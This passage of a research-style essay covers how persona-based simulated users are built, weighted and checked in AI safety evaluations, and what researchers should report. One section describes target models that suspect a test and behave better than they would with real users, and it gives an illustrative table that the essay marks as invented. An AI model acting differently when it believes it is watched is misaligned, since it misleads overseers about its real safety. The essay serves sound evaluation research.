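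Neither measure shows whether a program generates each combination as often as it should. A program that produced every combination in the reference data once, and then repeated one of them a million times, would score 100% on both. The small model with ordered attributes had the highest feasibility of any program that created new combinations, but it reproduced the frequencies of single attributes much less accurately than the neural networks Lim and colleagues compared it with.

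Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, add a measure called novelty, the share of valid combinations missing from the training sample that the program produces. In the example with ten people, if the training sample had contained only A, the program would have recovered one of the three missing combinations, for a novelty of 33%. A second version accounts for how common each combination is. Five people have the missing combinations, and the program's output matches three of them, for a novelty of 60%.

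Abbasi and colleagues trained their programs on 1% of a Montreal travel survey. Changes meant to make the programs explore more combinations raised feasibility from 89.8% to 91.9–93.5% and novelty from 60.0% to 63.7–70.6%. Frequency-adjusted novelty was lower, rising from 47.9% to 54.5–57.9%. Their diversity figures can't be compared with Kim and Bansal's, because Abbasi and colleagues count each combination once, however many people have it.

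### Why a missing combination may still be real

All these studies treat a combination as infeasible if it is missing from the reference data, but the reference data are samples too, so they can omit real combinations. By Kim and Bansal's figures, a program that perfectly reproduced their full dataset would score 56.4% for feasibility when measured against the 5% sample. The other 43.6% of its records would count as infeasible, although they all describe real respondents.

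The full datasets have the same weakness. The Montreal survey covers about 4% of the region's population, so if 20 people there share a combination, the chance that the survey missed all of them is 0.96^20, or about 44%. An impossible combination is certain to be absent. Absence from the survey therefore raises the odds that a combination is impossible, rather than real but this rare, by a factor of only about 2.3 (1/0.44).

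Of Abbasi and colleagues' programs, the one with the highest novelty produced 6,408 different combinations of attributes, about 3,200 of which were not in the survey. These new combinations accounted for only 8% of the generated people. Some must be impossible, but others may describe residents whom the survey did not reach.

Kim and Bansal tried to distinguish implausible combinations from real ones missing from the sample by measuring how far each was from the sampled combinations. The real ones tended to be closer than combinations missing from the full dataset. Penalising their neural network for generating combinations far from the sample raised its feasibility from 79.7% to 89.0%, but its diversity fell from 80.2% to 74.7%, so the penalty also excluded some real combinations. Distance can also miss implausible personas, because a five-year-old accountant may differ from a real accountant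 in only one attribute.

The absence of a pair of common attributes from survey data is stronger evidence of implausibility than the absence of a whole profile. In a survey of 150,000 people where 20% are under 16 and 1% are accountants, about 300 would be child accountants if age and occupation were unrelated. Finding none is strong evidence that children are much less likely to be accountants, but it doesn't prove that no child is one. With no cases among 150,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 50,000, or 1,000 people in a country of 50 million. Only outside knowledge, such as how long it takes to qualify, can rule out child accountants.

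A reference sample is more useful for checking the whole population of personas, as in Bae's comparison of Nemotron-Personas with official statistics.

### Blind human judgement

People can also read profiles and judge which ones could be real. The test is more informative if it mixes generated profiles with unlabeled profiles of real people, because readers who know that a profile is artificial may look harder for faults. Including real profiles also makes it possible to measure how often readers mistakenly judge a real person's profile to be implausible.

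Human readers can notice problems that no rule covers, but they have stereotypes too. If many of them reject the profile of a real nurse who votes differently from most nurses, their verdicts on simulated nurses are unreliable. They also read one profile at a time, so they will not notice that a population contains too few such nurses.

In a blind study, readers' average accuracy can be close to chance even when some simulated users are plainly artificial. Suppose that half the cases are simulated, and that readers recognise 10% of the simulated users with certainty and guess about everyone else. They would be right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing alone. To find the plainly artificial users, researchers need the results for each case, or a separate score for unusual personas.

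### From profiles to conversations

Checking a conversation is a different task from checking a profile. If a model plays the five-year-old accountant as an adult, the conversation may seem realistic because it hides the contradiction in the profile. A plausible persona can also behave implausibly. CompanionSafe instructs the simulated user to stay in character but also to keep up the pressure when the AI companion deflects. The model that played the users was the one that provoked the most unsafe replies, which does not necessarily make it the most realistic. About 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe only after the companion's first reply, so checking only the opening message for realism would miss the later user messages that may have led to the unsafe replies.

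As a simple check on conversations, Lv and colleagues flag any user message longer than 1,500 characters, since it may mean that the simulated user has started doing the assistant's job. Among real users, 99.2% of follow-up messages are shorter. The rule flagged 7% of simulated sessions, but not all of them had necessarily gone wrong. A real session with eight follow-up messages would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.992^8) of including at least one long message, if lengths are independent. Exempting pasted code would prevent some of these false flags.

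In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checks detect known faults. They had a model play the user in replays of real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on websites, games and other projects. They then ran the same sessions with one of ten deliberate faults and recorded whether each set of checks gave the faulty replays a lower score. The faults included approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal, switching language and favouring one agent.

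Four existing sets of checks caught six, six, five and none of the ten faults. None of the four detected favouritism, and some of their overall scores were higher when the user approved broken work. Zhou and colleagues designed a new set that caught all ten, but they designed it to address the gaps they had found, so new faults would be a harder test.

The checks that caught faulty replays also rejected some real users' conversations. At a threshold that let through 5% of faulty replays, the new persona score rejected 32% of real users' conversations, compared with 72% for the best existing set.

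None of the ten faults was an implausible combination of attributes. The closest, called a persona swap, changed only the user's writing style. The same method would work for an eleventh fault that changes the user's age so that it no longer fits their job. The test would also need a control that replaces a typical user with an unusual but real one, because a check that penalised both changes would be detecting rarity rather than implausibility.

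### Do implausible personas make a model suspect a test?

A target model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make its safety score misleading. In automated audits, one model typically plays the user while another scores the transcript. The scores can cover how realistic the conversation looks and whether the target model said it suspected a test.

Realism and suspicion scores measure different things. A judge may find a conversation artificial even if the target model raises no objection, and a target model may suspect a test without saying so. Suspicion can also have causes other than the persona, such as a contrived plot or overly convenient evidence, so a correlation between low realism and suspicion would not show that implausible personas were responsible.

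No published experiment appears to have shown that implausible personas make target models suspect a test. It is a reasonable guess for impossible people who reveal their attributes in conversation, and less likely when the target model never learns them. A direct test would keep the task the same and change only what the user reveals. These results are invented:

| User | Target model says it suspects a test |
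|---|---|
| Accountant aged 41, liberal, wants less military spending | 3% |
| Accountant aged 41, liberal, wants more military spending | 4% |
| Child aged 5, no job | 15% |
| Accountant aged 5 | 40% |

In this example, a five-year-old user raises some suspicion even without a job, and the job adds another 25 points. The liberal who wants more military spending raises almost none, so there is no reason to exclude her on these grounds. The researcher should also compare how safely the model behaves with each user, because it may suspect a test without saying so. If the model were suspicious of the liberal, it might also mistake real users like her for part of a test.

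## Should unusual personas be removed, kept or reweighted?

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company that wants to estimate how often its chatbot flatters customers needs simulated customers in realistic proportions. If the company wants to know whether the chatbot endangers anyone, it needs more unusual personas than a realistic sample would contain. To find out why the chatbot behaves as it does, the company needs personas that differ in one attribute at a time, even if some of them match no real person.

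| Question | Personas to use | Impossible people |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave on average? | A sample that matches the population, or another sample with weights | Leave out, because their share of the population is zero |
| How badly does it treat any user? | Many unusual but real kinds of people, with repeated conversations for each | Leave out, because nobody can suffer the failure |
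| What causes the behaviour? | Matched personas that differ in one attribute | Possibly useful as a probe |

### Matching the population

An average score is hard to interpret without a realistic mix of users. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 variants of a retail agent, whose average score fell from 0.47 with one cooperative simulated user to 0.27 with personas who varied in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness. The second test was harder, but its score would estimate performance with a shop's real customers only if those customers had the same mix of temperaments.

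Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, argue that unrepresentative personas bias simulations. They compared six public persona collections with the personality-test answers of a million people, and found substantial mismatches in all six. They then wrote more than 160,000 personas from people's blogs and social media posts, and had models take the test as each persona. Their program favoured personas whose answers were more common among people than among the other personas. The table compares 5,000 personas selected this way with 5,000 drawn at random from the same pool:

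| What the researchers compared with human data | Error, random | Error, matched | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the test used for matching | 0.263 | 0.186 | 29% |
| Answers to three other questionnaires | 0.239 | 0.226 | 5% |
| Correlations between traits | 0.380 | 0.365 | 4% |

Matching helped mainly with the answers that the program had matched. Because the program selected personas by their answers, not their descriptions, it could match the totals with an unrealistic mix of people. For example, it could select enough supporters of military spending without including any liberals among them.

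The strongest objection to matching personas to the population is that researchers learn little about rare users. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a matched sample of 100 personas has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Even when the sample includes them, averaging can hide their results.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, show that an average safety score might hide much lower scores for some users. They asked professionals in health and finance to describe hypothetical clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without seeing these profiles, and a judge model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The judge rated the answers at about 5 ("safe") without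 a profile, but rated the same answers at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable client.

Suppose that 70% of users have low vulnerability and a safety score of 5.5, 20% have medium vulnerability and a score of 4, and 10% have high vulnerability and a score of 3. The average is 4.95, which still looks safe. The exact scores are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not validate their judge against human ratings, but a safety report still should not rely on the average alone.

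### Covering unusual people

A stress test needs rare users because they may expose serious failures, as Paglieri and colleagues argue. They add that if a set of personas covers everyone, researchers can always resample it to match a particular population. But resampling works only for the attributes that the set covers. A set with every combination of diet and budget, for example, may still contain only young people.

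A serious objection to deliberate coverage is that the worst result may come from chance or from a badly portrayed persona. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations with every kind of user. If a researcher tests 50 kinds of user with ten conversations each, there is a 97% chance that at least one kind will show a failure rate of 30% or more. The researcher might then wrongly report that those users are especially vulnerable.

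*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives separate results for each persona, platform and crisis stage, with ten trials per combination. In companion apps, between 30% and 100% of the trials in each combination contained at least five warning signs of harm. Separate results are more informative than one average, and these rates are too high for chance to explain the overall pattern. But ten trials are too few to rank the personas reliably, because a result of three in ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Researchers can deal with chance by running new conversations with the personas that had the worst results and reporting only the new rates. They also need a comparison with real people, because the model would probably repeat a bad portrayal in the new conversations.

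Impossible personas make the results of a worst-case search harder to interpret. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only to a five-year-old accountant, that persona sets the worst score even though no real user is in danger. But a real child can *claim* to be an accountant, so a researcher who cares about that risk should describe the persona as a child who lies about her job.

Because judges also reject real people as implausible, researchers should remove only personas that arithmetic, biology or law clearly rules out. They can keep doubtful ones in a separate group and check whether the conclusions change without them.

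### Using weights to get both

A researcher who wants both an average and a close look at unusual people can include extra unusual personas and correct the average afterwards. The correction, called importance weighting, gives each persona the weight

w = probability in the population / probability in the sample.

Suppose that 18% of a population have unusual combinations of attributes, but a test uses 90 unusual personas and 10 typical ones. Each unusual persona gets a weight of 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2, and each typical one gets 0.82 / 0.10 = 8.2. If the model flatters 30% of the unusual personas and 10% of the typical ones, the unweighted rate is 28%. The weighted rate is 0.18 × 30% + 0.82 × 10% = 13.6%, which is the population average if the rates for the two groups are accurate.

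An impossible persona has a weight of zero, so in a weighted average its conversations are wasted.

Weighting makes the average less precise, because most of it now depends on ten personas. The effective sample size estimates how many people drawn directly from the population would give equally precise results:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Here the weights add up to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 8.2 = 100, and their squares add up to 90 × 0.04 + 10 × 67.24 = 676. The effective sample size is 100² / 676, or about 15. The standard error shrinks with the square root of this number, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, so it is about 2.6 times as large as with 100 personas in realistic proportions. A less extreme mix costs much less:

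| Unusual personas | Typical personas | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 82 | 1 and 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.36 and 1.64 | 71 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.2 and 8.2 | 15 |

Splitting the sample evenly between unusual and ordinary personas nearly triples the number of unusual ones and keeps 71% of the effective sample size. If a test needs far more unusual personas than that, the researcher can estimate the average from a separate sample that matches the population.

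Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that the formula is a rough approximation because it doesn't account for the outcome being measured. If the model flattered 30% of unusual people and never flattered typical ones, the ten typical personas in the 90:10 sample would add no uncertainty. The average would then be as precise as one from about 680 people drawn at random, rather than the 15 the formula gives. The formula also doesn't account for variety, so it gives 100 equally weighted copies of one persona an effective sample size of 100.

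Researchers need to know how common each kind of persona is to calculate the weights. Nobody knows this for complete profiles with 26 attributes, so in practice researchers have to base the weights on a few attributes that matter for the test, such as political leaning and views on defence. When only the marginal distributions are available, a common method called raking adjusts the weights for one attribute after another until all the totals match. In an experiment in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026), raking reduced the effective sample size to about 1.2% of the actual one. At that rate, 100,000 personas would give estimates about as precise as 1,200 equally weighted ones. Neither raking nor any other weighting method can add a combination that the sample lacks, so a sample with no liberals who want a larger army will still have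 none after weighting.

### Why weights cannot correct a bad portrayal

Weights correct how much each persona counts, but not what the model does when it plays that persona. Suppose that an argument shifts typical people by 5 points and liberals who want a larger army by 8, but the model exaggerates the liberals' shift to 30. These liberals are 6% of the population:

| Calculation | Average shift |
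|---|---|
| Real people | 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 8 = 5.2 |
| Simulation with correct weights | 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 30 = 6.5 |
| Simulation without these liberals | 5.0 |

Removing the liberals brings the average closer to the truth than weighting them correctly does. This is an argument for removal when only the average matters and a comparison with people has shown that the model portrays a group badly. But the result describes only the remaining 94% of the population, and the report should say so. Without a comparison with people, the researcher cannot know whether removing the group would make the average better or worse.

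### Finding a cause

Matched personas that differ in one attribute don't have to represent a population. Suchecki and Florès left their main analysis unweighted because they wanted to compare people and models on matched profiles, not to estimate European opinion. Adding survey weights made little difference. It changed the share of variation in answers that the profile could predict from 19.2% to 17.9% for people and from 69.5% to 69.2% for Gemini.

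Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, simulated a social network of 500 users, all played by GPT-4o mini, in which Democrats and Republicans formed almost no links with each other. On Twitter, 20 to 33% of links cross party lines. To find the cause, the researchers removed the lists of people and groups that each persona loved or hated, then the party membership, and finally the past vote. Removing these statements from the personas significantly increased the number of links between parties, while removing them from the public biographies that other users saw made little difference.

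This is good evidence that the wording of the personas caused much of the division. It does not show how much each of the three statements contributed, because the researchers removed them cumulatively and in one order. Testing all eight combinations would separate their effects. An average of those effects over many profiles would again depend on each profile's weight, as in a conjoint experiment.

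Impossible people can be useful here because they separate attributes that always occur together in reality. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model decides how to explain tax from the user's age or from their job. With invented results:

| User | Model gives an explanation suitable for a child |
|---|---|
| Aged 5, no job given | 95% |
| Aged 41, accountant | 5% |
| Aged 5, accountant | 30% |

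In most replies to the five-year-old accountant, the job influences the model more than the age does. No such user exists, but the result suggests a risk for real children who mention something associated with adults. The researcher should then test realistic personas, such as a 12-year-old who helps with the accounts in the family shop. If the model treats her as a child, the effect may be limited to impossible personas.

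### What researchers validate and report

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to validation. The benchmark, released in September 2026, has 11 tests that compare simulated survey respondents with real ones, and which tests a simulation needs depends on its planned use. A study of overall opinion needs accurate answer distributions, including within each group if it compares groups. A study of persuasion needs accurate reactions to experimental changes. The benchmark has no overall pass mark because a simulation can do well on one test and badly on another.

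The tests covered nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and used data from 20 human sources. In one experiment, people rated the same political argument when it was attributed to different messengers. Changing the messenger shifted their ratings by an average of 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average error in predicting these shifts ranged from 0.23 points for Grok 4.3 to 1.10 points for Claude Opus 5, about twice the average shift.

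Filtering out inconsistent personas may also remove realistic ones, because real people sometimes contradict themselves. In one personality survey, people agreed with two opposite statements about themselves, or rejected both, about 8% of the time. Some models did so more often, including Qwen3.8-27B at 24%. In another study, people and models said how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. A filter that rejected any sequence of answers in which belief ever fell as agreement rose would have removed 48% of the human sequences and none of the models' sequences.

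None of the 11 tests sorts respondents by how unusual their attributes are, and small groups are already hard to assess. In one of the human sources, only one of 400 combinations of question and demographic group had enough respondents for a comparison. Chidichimo and colleagues list the rest as unassessed so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

One comparison used only the 430 of 512 profiles that had passed an accuracy check, and the researchers state that the results may not apply to the other 82 people. They also calculated how much missing answers could change each result. Mistral's predictions had seemed to get worse with more detailed profiles, but this became uncertain once they allowed for the missing answers.

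Such detail is uncommon. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 persona studies from the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), found that 60% used artificial settings unlikely to resemble real chatbot use. About half mentioned no demographic attributes in the main text. Although 70% linked to a code repository, some repositories contained only sample personas. The review's checklist covers the task, the population, the data source, realism, reproducibility and how widely the results apply. It has no item on how many personas the researchers discarded or whether results differ for unusual ones.

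A short report on the personas in a safety test should therefore include:

- **How the researchers chose the personas.** This covers the source of each attribute, which attributes they drew together, and any weights, with the effective sample size.
- **Whom they excluded.** *PersonaFactory* (2026) reports that it generated 795,743 personas and kept 743,010, and that the result is younger, more educated and more at ease with technology than the public. A breakdown by reason and by type of person would also show whether a filter had removed unusual people.
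- **Results for typical, unusual and doubtful personas separately.** In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), simulated users passed a check of whether they followed their personas and instructions 95.7% of the time on average. If 5% of personas were unusual, the same average could arise from a pass rate of 97.6% for typical personas and only 60% for unusual ones.
- **A comparison with people, including unusual ones.** It should use the same measure as the safety test, because accurate survey answers don't guarantee accurate reactions to an argument.

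An invented report could be as short as this:

A program generated 509 personas. Written rules removed nine impossible ones, which left 250 with typical views and 250 with incongruous views. The chatbot flattered 14% of the typical personas and 22% of the incongruous ones. Weighting the results to match a population in which 18% of people hold incongruous views gives an overall rate of 15%, with an effective sample size of 355. When 100 real people with incongruous views took the same test, the chatbot flattered 19% of them.

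The human comparison is the expensive part. If 6% of the population are liberals who want more military spending, finding 100 of them means screening about 1,700 people. With a sample of 100, the 19% figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal a badly distorted portrayal but not a slightly distorted one.
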